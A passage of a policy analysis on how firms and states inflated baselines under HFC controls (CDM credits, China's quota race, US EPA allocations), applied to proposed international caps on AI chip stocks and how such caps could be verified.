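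In November 2011 the Board adopted the revision, which cut the number of credits by about two-thirds but did not apply to crediting periods already under way. At the same meeting it renewed the Ulsan project under the old method, backdated to January 2010, according to a press release by the scheme's critics on PR Newswire. The critics calculated that the plant could receive up to 4.3 million credits for the 23 months to the end of November 2011, or about 2.2 million a year. UNFCCC lists 422,912 a year for the plant's next crediting period, from 2017 to 2023, under the new method.

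Some economists doubted that lower limits could work. Calel (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM: A comment*, argued that a developer can first build or run a harmful plant, knowing that the Board will then prefer to credit the destruction of its waste rather than let the waste escape. Calel concluded that the Board had to find a way to commit itself to refusing credits, or else leave such gases to a fund that pays for the cuts directly.

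Calel counts the burned gas as a gain for the Board, but leaves out the extra emissions that the credits allow their buyers. Once these are included, issuing credits for waste gas made only to be burned leaves total emissions as high as if the gas had escaped, so the Board would gain nothing by issuing them. In practice the Board cut the credits sharply, though it also released those it had held back and gave Ulsan the old terms.

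Buyers ended most of the trade in HFC-23 credits. The European Union proposed in November 2010 to stop companies in its carbon market from using them, and its ban took effect after April 2013. New Zealand stopped accepting them in December 2012. Munnings and colleagues consider such bans unfounded if they rest only on the claim that the credits did not represent real cuts. A buyer could also reasonably object to the price, but the bans did not provide another way to pay for running the burners.

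### What happened when the payments ended

The plants had burners, but most had no buyers for their credits and no legal duty to burn the HFC-23. Burning it cost very little, but an owner still saved money by switching the burner off. Munnings and colleagues cite an estimate that the plants would release the equivalent of 112 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year if they stopped burning the gas.

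China began subsidising its CDM plants in 2015, with payments that fell over the following years and stopped after 2019. In 2016, India ordered its producers to destroy HFC-23. Since 2020, the Kigali Amendment has required countries that have joined it to destroy HFC-23 from HCFC-22 plants as far as practicable.

Stanley and colleagues calculated in *Increase in global emissions of HFC-23 despite near-total expected reductions* (2020) that emissions should have fallen by 87 per cent between 2014 and 2017 if governments' reports of these measures were right. Their atmospheric measurements instead showed emissions rising to about 15,900 tonnes in 2018, then the highest on record. Adam and colleagues, in *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment* (2024), put the peak at 17,300 tonnes in 2019 and found that emissions fell to 14,000 tonnes in 2023, still five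 times what countries had reported for 2021.

These measurements cannot show how much of the rise came from former CDM plants that switched off their burners. Newer factories never qualified for credits, and HCFC-22 production for making plastics had kept growing. Stanley and colleagues thought that either the reported cuts had not fully happened or some factories were making HCFC-22 without reporting it. Adam and colleagues found that sources unconnected with HCFC-22 could explain only a small part of the gap, though the size of that part was very uncertain.

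Under the CDM, an operator gained from making more waste gas, but an independent verifier had to confirm how much the plant had burned before the Board issued credits. A plant now required to destroy the gas gains instead by claiming to have burned more than it did. The HFC-23 released in 2023 was equivalent to about 164 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, at 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of HFC-23. At the running cost estimated in 2010, burning all of it would have cost about $13 million, not counting new burners for plants that had none.

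## Dividing a national cap among firms

Operators of HFC-23 projects gained directly from a high baseline because they earned the credits themselves. A company that makes or imports refrigerants under the Montreal Protocol gains only when its government divides the national limit among firms. Governments usually base each firm's share on its past production or imports, so a firm can get a larger share by producing or importing more in the reference years, whatever its government wants.

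The size of the gain depends on whether the national limit is already fixed. Suppose three firms each make 100 tonnes a year, and one makes an extra 30 tonnes in one of three reference years, raising its average to 110 tonnes.

- If the national limit was already fixed at 300 tonnes, the firm gets 300 × 110 ÷ 310, or 106.5 tonnes a year. Its two rivals lose 3.2 tonnes each.
- If the same three years also set the national limit, the limit rises to 310 tonnes and the firm gets 110. Its rivals lose nothing, and the country may make 10 tonnes more every year.

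Under a fixed national cap, a firm that inflates its baseline only takes allowances from other firms. When data from the same years set both the cap and the firms' shares, inflation also raises the total that the treaty permits. For China's HFC producers, those years were 2020 to 2022.

### China's race for HFC quotas

China makes about 70 per cent of the world's HFCs and exports roughly half of them, according to Inside Climate News' *China Moves to Freeze Production of Climate Super-Pollutants*. Its producers had known since October 2016 which years would set the national limit, and they expected the government to divide it among them according to sales. The trade journal China Chemical Reporter wrote in August 2020 that some had hurried to build HFC plants to compete for larger quotas in the reference period.

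The table gives figures for the three main gases. Except for the quotas, the figures are commercial market data from the trade journal, a Securities Times newspaper article (*配额之争尘埃落定 氟化工产业格局有望重塑*), and a stockbroker's report by Tang, Zhang and Xing (2024) in *制冷剂*.

| Gas | Capacity added in 2019, tonnes | Capacity growth, 2018–2022 | Capacity, September 2022, tonnes | Output, 2021, tonnes | Quota for 2024, tonnes |
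|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HFC-32 | 80,000 | 62% | 502,000 | 244,000 | 239,563 |
| HFC-125 | 60,000 | 37% | 342,000 | 157,000 | 165,668 |
| HFC-134a | 30,000 | 55% | 335,000 | 151,000 | 215,670 |

Producers built so much capacity that more than half of it stood idle. They also cut prices to sell more. Juhua, the largest, sold 46 per cent more HFCs to outside buyers in 2020 than in 2019, at prices 32 per cent lower, and its net profit fell from 899 million yuan to 95 million. By the end of 2022, HFC-32 sold for 12,000 to 14,000 yuan a tonne and cost about 18,000 to make, a loss of roughly $600 to $900 a tonne.

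Staff at three producers explained these losses to Securities Times in January 2023. An employee of Sanmei said sales in 2023 would no longer affect the quota, so the firm had no reason to keep selling at a loss. Yonghe had stopped making HFC-32 a month or two earlier because it thought it had already made enough to get the quota it wanted. Juhua's representative said the company had sacrificed profit during the three years and would get the largest quota under any rule.

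The losses could be a good investment. Suppose a firm made 1,000 extra tonnes of HFC-32 in each of the three years and lost 5,000 yuan on each tonne, or 15 million yuan in total. It would gain a quota of 1,000 tonnes a year. If HFC-32 later earned a profit of 3,000 yuan a tonne, the firm would recover its losses, ignoring interest, by the end of 2028, before the first cut in the limit. A firm that did not raise its output would still have had to sell at the low price and would have received a smaller quota.

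On 28 December 2021 the Ministry of Ecology and Environment banned new capacity, from 1 January 2022, for five HFCs that made up more than 75 per cent of China's HFC output. Inside Climate News reported that plants with an approved environmental assessment might still go ahead. The ban came two years into the reference period and did not limit output from existing plants, so HFC-32 producers could have doubled their output in 2022 without building anything. It also protected existing firms by keeping new competitors out in 2022, the last year of the reference period.

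### How the ministry set the quotas

The Ministry of Ecology and Environment's draft rules for 2024, *2024年度氢氟碳化物配额总量设定与分配实施方案（征求意见稿）*, gave each firm a quota for each gas equal to its average output from 2020 to 2022. The final plan of November 2023 kept this formula. Before issuing quotas, the ministry had outside auditors and industry experts check the output of every HFC producer in the country for those years. These checks cannot identify output that was real but that a firm produced to win a quota.

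Capacity alone did not entitle a firm to a quota. Shandong Hua'an had about a tenth of China's HFC-32 capacity at the end of 2021, but it isn't among the nine firms with an HFC-32 quota for 2024. A subsidiary of Juhua received 35 per cent of the HFC-32 quota, although Juhua had only 26 per cent of the capacity at the end of 2021. The draft also denied quotas to firms that had dismantled their plants, or that the authorities had caught using them to make other ozone-depleting substances illegally. A plant that opened legally after 2022 could get a quota only by taking one over from another producer.

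China's limit on HFC production is 1.853 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year, including the addition for HCFCs described earlier. For 2024, the Ministry of Ecology and Environment allocated about 1.38 billion tonnes, or three-quarters of the limit, calculated by multiplying each gas's quota by its warming potential. The ministry said in its explanation of the draft, *《2024年度氢氟碳化物配额总量设定与分配实施方案（征求意见稿）》编制说明*, that it was holding back most of the HCFC part to avoid further oversupply.

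Prices then rose steadily in 2024 and 2025, according to the trade website CHEAA. The ministry raised the total quota from about 746,000 tonnes in 2024 to about 798,000 for 2026. Tang and colleagues calculated that a price rise of 1,000 yuan a tonne would add about 250 million yuan a year to Juhua's profit. At that rate, a rise of 3,200 yuan a tonne lasting one year would make up for the whole fall in its profit between 2019 and 2020.

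### How much of the output was inflation?

The motive is better documented here than in any other case under the Montreal Protocol. Staff at listed companies had a reason to present losses to shareholders as an investment, and stockbrokers who recommend the shares had a reason to repeat that claim. But the ministry had nothing to gain when it wrote, in its explanation of the draft, that producers kept HFCs in ample supply during the reference years to raise their quotas. Yonghe's decision to stop once it expected enough quota also fits that motive.

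Neither the ministry nor the producers estimated how many extra tonnes this meant. A firm that wins customers from a rival raises its own quota but doesn't change the national baseline, so Juhua's 46 per cent increase doesn't show that China's output grew. Cheap gas doesn't increase the amount each air conditioner needs. The race could raise the national baseline only if customers at home or abroad used more gas or stockpiled it.

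Demand was also growing before the reference period. Peking University (2019) estimated that consumption was growing by 20 per cent a year, which would mean 44 per cent over two years. HFC-32 output seems to have grown more slowly. If the 2024 quota is the three-year average, and the commercial figures of 244,000 tonnes for 2021 and 255,000 for 2022 are right, output was about 220,000 tonnes in 2020 and rose by only 16 per cent over the next two years. Juhua's representative said that the pandemic had held demand down throughout the period, so the race may partly have offset this. Without a reliable estimate of normal demand, nobody can say whether China's baseline ended up above or below what ordinary growth would have produced.

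The figures for HFC-134a are inconsistent. Its quota implies average output of 215,670 tonnes, but the commercial figure for 2021 is 151,000. Tang and colleagues estimate that the plants ran at 55 per cent of capacity in 2022, which would be at most about 184,000 tonnes. To produce that average, output in 2020 would have to have exceeded 300,000 tonnes. Firms could move quota from one gas to another, but only up to 10 per cent. The commercial data may have missed some producers, since two commercial datasets also give different figures for total capacity. An auditor with access to the ministry's records should still compare HFC-134a output with purchases of raw materials.

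Chinese firms' competition for quotas may also have raised other countries' baselines, even if no importer was thinking of its own allowance. Tang and colleagues name Brazil, Mexico and Thailand among the main buyers of Chinese HFCs. Those countries' reference years were also 2020 to 2022, when their importers could buy Chinese gas below cost. China's HFC exports then fell by 45,000 tonnes in 2023, to 343,000 tonnes, and in the first quarter of 2024 they were 23 per cent lower than a year earlier. Importers could also have bought less in 2023 because prices were rising or because they had stock left over.

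China's HCFC baseline may have been high for an unrelated reason. Tang and colleagues point out that its reference years, 2009 and 2010, coincided with a national subsidy for rural households that bought appliances. They think demand in those years was so high that the HCFC limit did little to restrict supply at first. China Chemical Reporter wrote that HCFC prices rose significantly once quotas began in 2013, but the price history in the broker's report shows the main gas, HCFC-22, near its low from 2012 to 2016. Producers who raced for HFC quotas hoping for quick price rises were taking a larger risk than the journal suggested.

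### American allowances for past imports

The United States controls HFCs under the American Innovation and Manufacturing (AIM) Act of 2020. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published its first rules for dividing the national limit among firms in October 2021, in *Phasedown of Hydrofluorocarbons* (2021). The EPA averaged each firm's three highest years between 2011 and 2019, which did not have to be consecutive. It then divided each firm's average by the sum of all firms' averages to find that firm's share, as AHRI (2023), the air-conditioning industry's association, explains.

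For 2022 and 2023, a firm generally also had to have been active in 2020. For 2024, the EPA required activity in 2021 or 2022 but kept the same years for calculating each firm's share, according to EPA's *Phasedown of Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs)*. The EPA will use a similar method until 2028. Firms that had left the business received no allowances to sell, and no firm could increase its share by importing more after the rules appeared.

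Taking the best years protects a firm that had a fire or lost a customer in one year, but it also gives more weight to an inflated year. In the example of three firms, 30 extra tonnes in one year raise the firm's best-three average to 110, so it gains 6.5 tonnes a year. With an average of all nine years, it would gain only 2.2. When governments agreed the Kigali Amendment in 2016, an American importer could have guessed that recent imports would one day earn allowances, and made 2017 to 2019 its baseline by importing more in those years. This would have been a gamble because no law yet limited HFCs and Congress might have chosen earlier years.

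The EPA could check firms' claims against its Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program, which already required large HFC importers to file yearly figures. It fined three importers $382,473, $275,000 and $247,601 for failing to report quantities they had imported, according to *Importers Penalized for HFC Violations*, a notice from the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. An importer that had failed to report faced conflicting incentives, because disclosing past imports could support a claim for allowances but also lead to a fine. The EPA later amended the national consumption baseline after firms submitted corrected data.

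### What the EPA did about wrong data

If a firm submits false, inaccurate or misleading data, the EPA can retire its allowances, so that they expire unused, or revoke them and give them to other firms. It can also withhold allowances until the firm complies, or ban the firm from receiving any. The EPA's *Administrative Consequences Under the HFC Allocation Rule* lists five firms that lost allowances for misreported data, all through retirement.

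| Firm | Allowances for | Retired, tonnes of CO2 equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Altair Partners | 2022 | 2,445,552 |
| Altair Partners | 2023 | 2,449,616 |
| AutoZone Parts | 2023 | 1,022,991 |
| AW Product Sales & Marketing | 2023 | 194,506 |
| Waysmos USA | 2023 | 147,360 |
| ComStar International | 2023 | 27,435 |

The total is about 6.3 million tonnes, and Altair accounts for 78 per cent of it. Its loss for 2022 equals about 1,700 tonnes of HFC-134a. The EPA attributes that loss to misreported data "used for purposes of allocating allowances", which makes it the clearest American case of a wrong figure that enlarged a firm's share. The list does not show whether Altair or any of the others misreported on purpose.

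The EPA has said that it intends to add a 50 per cent premium for a first offence. For firms that imported HFCs without allowances, the list often shows the premium as a separate entry. AutoZone, for example, lost 21,763 tonnes for such imports and another 10,882 as the premium. The entries for misreported data show no premium, and Altair lost almost the same amount in both years. The EPA may therefore have taken back only the allowances that firms gained from the wrong data, which would not be enough to deter false reports.

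Revoking the allowances would have given other importers a reason to look for errors in each other's claims, because the EPA would have divided the revoked allowances among them. Retiring the allowances doesn't reward importers for finding errors, but it reduces the amount of HFC that firms may import that year.

Withholding allowances works well against missing reports. The EPA lists 11 cases in which it held back allowances because a firm had not sent a required report or audit. In eight of them, the documents arrived and the EPA released the allowances.

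### Seven years without shares

The United States had left more room for firms to inflate their HCFC baselines. Its national limit on HCFC consumption, 15,240 ODP-tonnes, took effect in 1996, but the EPA did not give firms allowances until January 2003. Before that, a firm could make or import more without using up allowances, and could hope that its higher volumes would later get it a larger share.

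HCFC consumption was about 15 per cent below the limit in the first two years, then rose close to it in 1998 and 1999, according to EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (2009). Competition among firms for future shares would produce such a rise, but so would ordinary demand, since HCFCs were replacing CFCs, which developed countries had just phased out. The EPA does not attribute the rise to either.

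The EPA gave each firm a separate baseline for each gas and phased out the most damaging gases first, beginning with HCFC-141b, which limited what a firm could gain by building up its record. A firm that had done so in HCFC-141b would have kept little of the benefit, whereas a single allowance covering all HCFCs would have let it switch to another gas. In its 2009 rule, the EPA also had to decide whether a firm's baseline should reflect allowances acquired from other firms or converted from one gas to another. If every such transfer counts, a firm can raise its baseline for a gas without producing any of it.

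### Ways to share a cap

The table compares methods for the same three firms, one of which adds 30 tonnes in a single year. The methods in the last two rows do not use past output.

| Method | Gain from the 30 tonnes | Other ways to gain | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of years announced ahead, which also set the national limit | 10 tonnes a year | Overstating output | Sales at a loss, idle plants and a higher national limit |
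| Best three of nine past years, with a fixed limit | 6.5 tonnes a year, if the firm guessed the years beforehand | False or selectively corrected reports | Firms that grew recently get too little |
| Equal shares for newcomers | None | Registering several companies | Shares may be too small to use |
| Auction | None | Understating later output or imports | Firms must pay, and small ones may be outbid |

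Equal shares remove the reason to inflate output but reward a firm for appearing to be several firms. If ten newcomers divide a reserve of 30 tonnes, each gets three. If one of them registers five more companies, it holds six of the 15 shares and gets 12 tonnes. The regulator then has to check who owns each company instead of how much each one imported.

China and the United States both provided for new entrants but kept most allowances for established firms. China's draft set aside import quotas equal to 20 per cent of the import baseline for firms with no import record, and officials were to allocate them on application. The EPA gave new entrants allowances from a separate pool in 2022, then moved these firms into the general pool alongside the older importers from 2024, as ACHR News' *EPA Finalizes 2024-2028 HFC Allocation Rule* reported.

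An auction allocates allowances without regard to past output, so it needs no historical data. If China's limits raise HFC prices by 1,000 yuan a tonne, the holders of the 2024 quotas collect about 750 million yuan a year more from their customers. Under an auction, they would pay much of that to the government. Free allowances therefore pay most to the firms that raced hardest to build up their baselines. The EPA considered other methods for 2024 onwards but continued to base allowances on past output. When it designed the scheme, it wanted a transition that was "as seamless" as possible, and it gave weight to equity, speed and reliable data. An auction would have made established importers pay at once for the right to import, which they had previously had for free.

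Charging a fee for otherwise free allowances is a compromise. The European Union added such a fee for HFC quotas in its 2024 regulation, according to EIA's *欧盟《2024氟化温室气体法规手册》*. A fee equal to a third of an allowance's value would cut the gain from inflating a baseline by a third. Charging for permits reduced overstatement in the same way in the Malaysian experiment.

A government can also give firms less than the treaty allows. Japan allocates HFC production and imports according to each firm's past record, multiplied by a reduction rate that the government sets. Its ceiling for 2023 was 44.5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, 31 per cent below the treaty's limit, according to the economy ministry's *2025年 HFCの製造数量、輸入割当の限度数量について*. The lower ceiling reduces allocations based on inflated and accurate records alike, so it does not correct unfairness between firms, but it keeps a high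 national baseline from increasing the supply of refrigerant.

China could have removed most of firms' incentive to inflate the baseline by dividing its national limit according to their output in 2017 to 2019. The treaty would still have calculated the national baseline from 2020 to 2022 data, but a firm with a fifth of the earlier market would have received only a fifth of the allowance created by each extra tonne it produced. China would have had to announce the rule before 2020, and firms that had just built plants would have objected that their new capacity earned them no allowance.

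## Setting a compute cap from reported baselines

A compute cap is a limit on the AI computing power that a state or firm may own or use. Negotiators could calculate it from the stock of AI chips that each party declares. A party could then inflate that stock for the same reason that Chinese producers raced to make HFCs. By late November 2026 no government had adopted such a cap, and none was publicly negotiating one.

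The United States and China came closest, but the steps they agreed on in 2026 do not limit how many chips either country may hold. In September they agreed to exchange views on the risks of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that neither step restrains AI development or comes with verification or enforcement. The channel was not yet working in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) ("SI", for super intelligence, is the US government's term for AI). After Presidents Trump and Xi met again that month, the US Treasury Secretary announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans,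 Bessent says*).

One American export rule calculates a limit from a reported figure. In January 2026 the Trump administration released rules that would let Chinese customers buy up to half as many of Nvidia's H200 chips as American customers buy. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* estimated that this could allow up to 2 million sales. Every two extra chips counted as American sales would let Nvidia sell one more to China, so Nvidia would gain if the count included, for example, chips that American firms install abroad. But the Treasury Secretary said in November that China was ordering few H200s, and Nvidia would gain nothing from a higher limit if it could not fill the existing one.

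### What the proposals limit

The most detailed draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), sets the same fixed thresholds for everyone and needs no baseline. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt work on AI that would surpass humans at every mental task, wrote it. The treaty would ban any training run of more than 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), or arithmetic steps. Developers used about three times that much to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in 2025. Inspectors would have to approve and monitor runs above 10^22 FLOP.

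The draft measures chips in H100-equivalents, the computing speed of one Nvidia H100. Any group of chips faster than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility open to inspectors. The thresholds would be the same for every country, regardless of how many chips it owned when the treaty took effect.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares MIRI's draft with seven other proposals. Four of the eight limit training, at thresholds from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Two of those four also limit computing speed, at roughly 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. The other four proposals deal with verification and leave the thresholds open. The paper sorts the measures into more than 30 categories, and none is a freeze at current holdings or a division of computing power according to holdings. No government or research group appears to have published a worked-out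 proposal of that kind for countries.

Two of the eight proposals include caps on chip production, which could introduce baselines indirectly. Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China could limit yearly production to what is needed to replace ageing chips, plus a modest expansion. Someone would then have to estimate how many chips wear out each year. If a country has 10 million chips and replaces them every four years, it needs 2.5 million a year. If it claims they last only three years, its claimed need rises to 3.3 million.

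*AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project recommends, also caps production. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) quotes the plan as having countries cap their total output of robots and computing power and sell permits to the highest bidder. Companies would get no permits for past purchases, but countries could still gain by inflating their baselines, because the plan limits growth to fourfold a year and a growth limit needs a starting level. If each country declared its own starting level, one that overstated it by 20 per cent could produce 20 per cent more in every later year.

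For companies, past use does appear as an option. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, propose tradable allowances for the computing that companies use to run AI models after training. They describe two ways in which existing carbon markets hand out free allowances. One is grandfathering:

Allowance = reduction factor × use in a baseline period

If allowances were set at 0.9 times baseline use, a company that used 100 units of computing in the baseline period would receive 90. If it had raised its use to 120 by running pointless work, it would receive 108 and would not need to cut its real use. The other method, benchmarking, multiplies a company's current output by a standard amount of computing per unit of output. This rewards efficient companies, but companies could inflate their output instead.

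A company might be able to inflate its baseline very cheaply by generating extra output. Bornstein and Bedi put OpenAI's traffic at about 2.5 billion prompts a day and the electricity for one prompt at up to 0.34 watt-hours. A company of that size could increase its traffic by 10 per cent by sending itself 250 million prompts a day, which would use up to 85,000 kilowatt-hours. At an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost up to $8,500 a day. The company would also need idle chips, and the regulator would need a way to recognise prompts that no customer had sent.

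### What a party could inflate

If a treaty did freeze each party at its declared chip stock, there would be at least six ways to raise the figure.

A party could inflate its baseline by counting chips that no longer work. MIRI's draft would make this easy because it treats broken and surplus chips as working until inspectors certify their destruction. That rule suits a treaty with fixed thresholds because it prevents owners from secretly repairing supposedly broken chips. Under a freeze, the same rule would let a party count scrap in its baseline and later replace the scrap with working chips.

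A party could declare chips that it has ordered but not received, while the seller still lists them as its own. Shipments take days or weeks, so the treaty would have to set a single date for the count and specify who owns chips in transit.

A Chinese company might rent chips that an American firm owns in a Malaysian data centre. All three countries could claim the chips in their baselines, and each chip would then create three allowances. Counting each chip only in the country where it is located would prevent this, but would give host countries allowances for computing power that foreigners use.

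Chips differ in speed, so a treaty has to convert them to a common unit. For the H100 at 16-bit precision, Scher and colleagues use a rating of 990 trillion operations a second, while Bornstein and Bedi use 133.8 trillion. The higher rating applies to the circuits that multiply matrices, which do most of the work in AI, and the lower one to the chip's general-purpose circuits. A party that used the higher kind of rating for its own chips while others used the lower would multiply its baseline by more than seven.

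Even with careful definitions, baselines can differ by smaller amounts depending on how chips are compared. According to AI Frontiers, the H200 has about 32 per cent more processing power than Huawei's best chip and 50 per cent more memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its data. A stock of 100,000 Huawei chips therefore equals about 75,800 H200s by processing power and 66,700 by memory bandwidth. China would prefer to use processing power, which would make its baseline 14 per cent higher than memory bandwidth would. MIRI's draft uses processing power because it matters most in training.

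If a treaty used megawatts as a stand-in for chips, a party could declare a building that had electricity and cooling but no AI chips. A data centre needs about 10 megawatts for 10,000 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 American cryptocurrency mines with an estimated capacity of 10,275 megawatts. If declared as AI data centres, these mines would count as about 10 million H100s, equal to about half the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that the research group Epoch AI counts worldwide.

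A party could inflate its baseline with real chips by buying more before the reference date. In the short run, this would mostly leave fewer chips for other buyers. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors and does most of the specialised packaging for AI chips, and only three firms make the memory these chips need. With a few years' notice, producers could expand output, so the rush would also increase the world's total number of chips.

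### Why a party might also hide chips

Under a freeze, declaring a chip adds to the allowance but also lets inspectors monitor its use. A party that wants more computing power for ordinary business would therefore overstate its stock, while one that wants to train a forbidden model would hide some of its chips, because undeclared chips don't count toward the cap.

A party can hide working chips and declare dead ones at the same time. Suppose a country has 100,000 working chips and 20,000 dead ones. It hides 20,000 working chips and declares the other 80,000 along with the dead ones. The declared total of 100,000 matches its true working stock, so an auditor who compares totals finds nothing wrong. The country then replaces the dead chips with new ones, as the freeze allows, and has 120,000 working chips, of which inspectors see 100,000. Two large errors in Guinea's HFC baseline probably cancelled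 out in much the same way. Inspectors could find the dead chips by testing individual machines, but this would not lead them to the hidden ones.

Smuggled chips create a related problem. Scher and colleagues think that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Counting those chips towards China's baseline would reward the smuggling. But if they were excluded, owners would have to give up any chips they declared, and so would have a strong reason to keep them hidden. The negotiators could count the chips at a reduced value, or let the owners keep using them in monitored facilities without adding them to the allowance.

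MIRI expects China and the United States each to assume that the other is hiding chips. Its draft hardly mentions over-reporting, since nobody gains from it when the thresholds are fixed. The exception is the draft's suggestion that governments could pay owners to hand over their chips, and could buy broken ones at a lower price. These payments would reward owners for collecting scrap, much as money for converting factories could have rewarded firms for building them. A cut-off date would help here as well.

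### A stock that lasts for years

The ozone treaty's baselines measure a yearly flow of gas, and each year's allowance is gone once somebody has used it. Chips are a stock that an owner uses for several years, and a freeze lets the owner replace each chip when it wears out. This difference changes the incentives in several ways.

Inflating a baseline by actually buying more costs less with chips than with refrigerants. An importer who bought extra refrigerant in 2020 had to store it or sell it cheaply, whereas a company that buys chips early can use them. Its extra cost is mainly interest and the chips' loss in value as better ones come out.

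Inspectors who doubt a declaration can also recount a stock of chips, whereas they cannot go back and weigh the gas that arrived in Nigeria in 2021. A recount works only while the chips exist, and the owner will have replaced many of them after a few years, so the parties would have to keep records of serial numbers from the start.

The baseline date matters much more when a stock is growing quickly. If computing power grows 2.5-fold a year and no chips wear out, 60 per cent of the stock is always less than a year old, and 37 per cent is less than six months old. If parties had 15 months' notice, as developing countries did for HCFCs, they could more than triple their computing power just by growing at the usual rate.

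Rival governments have agreed to freeze or limit stocks of weapons before. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, whose parties listed their large warships with their tonnage, and the SALT I treaty of 1972, which froze the number of Soviet and American launchers for strategic missiles. But a warship or a missile silo is large, expensive and hard to move, while 100 H100s with their cooling equipment fit in a 12-metre container.

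### Which checks are ready

A chip that a party reports but does not have is easier to detect than one it hides, because the party has to say where the reported chip is. If one in six entries in a register is false, inspectors who pick 26 entries at random and ask to see the chips have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. If only one entry in 100 is false, they need to check about 460 for the same chance. The inspectors would have to seal the sites or visit them on the same day, so that the party could not move chips from one site to the next ahead of them.

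The table matches each kind of inflation with a check. The last row covers hidden chips. The methods come mostly from the reports on verification, which are about detecting hidden chips and forbidden training, so applying them to inflated claims is an inference.

| Claim | Check | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Retired chips | Switch on a random sample and run a test program | Ready once inspectors can enter the site |
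| Undelivered chips | Compare the register with makers' sales and shipping records | Records exist, but sellers would have to open them |
| Leased chips | Match serial numbers between owners, hosts and cloud customers | Needs a shared register, which nobody has built |
| Conversion | Fix one rating for each model in the treaty and test samples | Ready once the parties agree on the ratings |
| Power without chips | Visit the building | Ready once inspectors can enter the site |
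| Rushed purchases | Compare delivery dates with earlier purchases | Records show when a party bought, but not why |
| Hidden chips | Satellite images, power use, sales records, whistleblowers | Fairly good above 10,000 H100s, poor below about 1,000 |

Sales records are the most useful of these, because they exist for past years and a buyer cannot easily rewrite the seller's copy. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed about 1.1 million to China without naming an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace much of the remainder, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. Much less is publicly known about where the chips are. Epoch AI has identified sites that hold about 15 per cent of all the chips, although it looked only for large sites.

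Satellite images work well for identifying large data centres. A facility with 10,000 H100s needs a cooling plant that looks out of place on a building of about 2,000 square metres, but at 1,000 H100s the cooling units look like those of a hospital or a supermarket. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a computer program that recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test images and missed all four smaller ones. They acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 H100s rests on that single analysis. Images also cannot show whether the racks inside are full, so they give weak protection against a party that includes an empty building in its baseline.

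Electricity records can expose an empty building, since idle racks draw little power. However, an owner could disguise it by running other machines there, because smelters and cryptocurrency mines draw steady power day and night, as data centres do. Koopmanschap and Barten use an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide.

Chips that report their own location would settle many of these questions, but they are the least ready. Chipmakers could add tracking through software updates, but owners might refuse the updates, and a determined government could probably defeat the tracking. Scher and colleagues think secure versions would take two to five years to develop. Adding them to existing chips might take another year or two, if someone had already located the chips.

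*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a more modest check for rented computing power, in which the seller compares a customer's stated use with its actual business. It also notes that somebody would have to verify the amounts if the United States limited how much computing power foreign cloud companies could sell to certain customers. The sales records would also show whether two parties had claimed the same rented chips. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on the computing power that Chinese firms can rent abroad, giving cloud companies more reason to keep such records.

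MIRI's draft would require every party to file a register of its chip groups within 120 days, but it estimates that finding all groups of between 16 and 100 H100s could take two years. A treaty that fixed baselines on the day of filing would accept the entries for the smallest sites long before anyone could check them. A provisional baseline that became final after the inspections would avoid this.

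Koopmanschap and Barten do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's inspectors, or whether national law would let foreign inspectors into private data centres. Those questions may be harder than the technical ones. Governments have long accepted unaudited baselines under the ozone treaty because a wrong figure for refrigerant rarely threatens anyone's security.

### An invented example: three parties and a freeze

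In this invented example, Party A has 6 million H100-equivalents, B has 3 million and C has 1 million. All three stocks grow 2.5-fold a year. The parties agree to freeze each stock at the level its owner declares, and B declares 3.6 million, 20 per cent more than it has.

B may now add 600,000 chips. A and C lose no chips, but B's share of the permitted total rises from 30 to 34 per cent. If the treaty instead fixes the world total at 10 million and divides it in proportion to declared stocks, B gets 3.4 million, A has to give up 340,000 chips and C has to give up 57,000. A and C would then have a direct reason to challenge B's figures.

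If the parties agree to freeze their stocks in six months' time, growth of 2.5-fold a year raises the total from 10 million to 15.8 million without any cheating. B's false declaration raised the total by only 6 per cent, which is 23 days of growth at that rate. Overstating its stock by 20 per cent gains B no more than a delay of about two and a half months would.

The delay also gives B time to buy more chips. It would normally add 1.74 million in those six months. If it buys 54 per cent more than that, it will have 5.7 million real chips instead of 4.7 million. If makers cannot raise their output so quickly, the extra 950,000 are chips that A and C would otherwise have bought.

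A party that is catching up gains from a delay even without rushing. If B's stock grew fourfold a year while the others' stocks grew 2.5-fold, a six-month delay would double B's stock and raise its share from 30 to 35 per cent. B would then have a reason to prolong the talks, and A would have a reason to end them quickly.

If the freeze uses the stocks of six months ago, B cannot raise its baseline by rushing to acquire more chips. Its true baseline is 1.9 million, and overstating it by 20 per cent gains only 380,000 chips. But the three parties together could keep using only 6.3 million of the 10 million chips they now own, and few governments would agree to switch off the rest.

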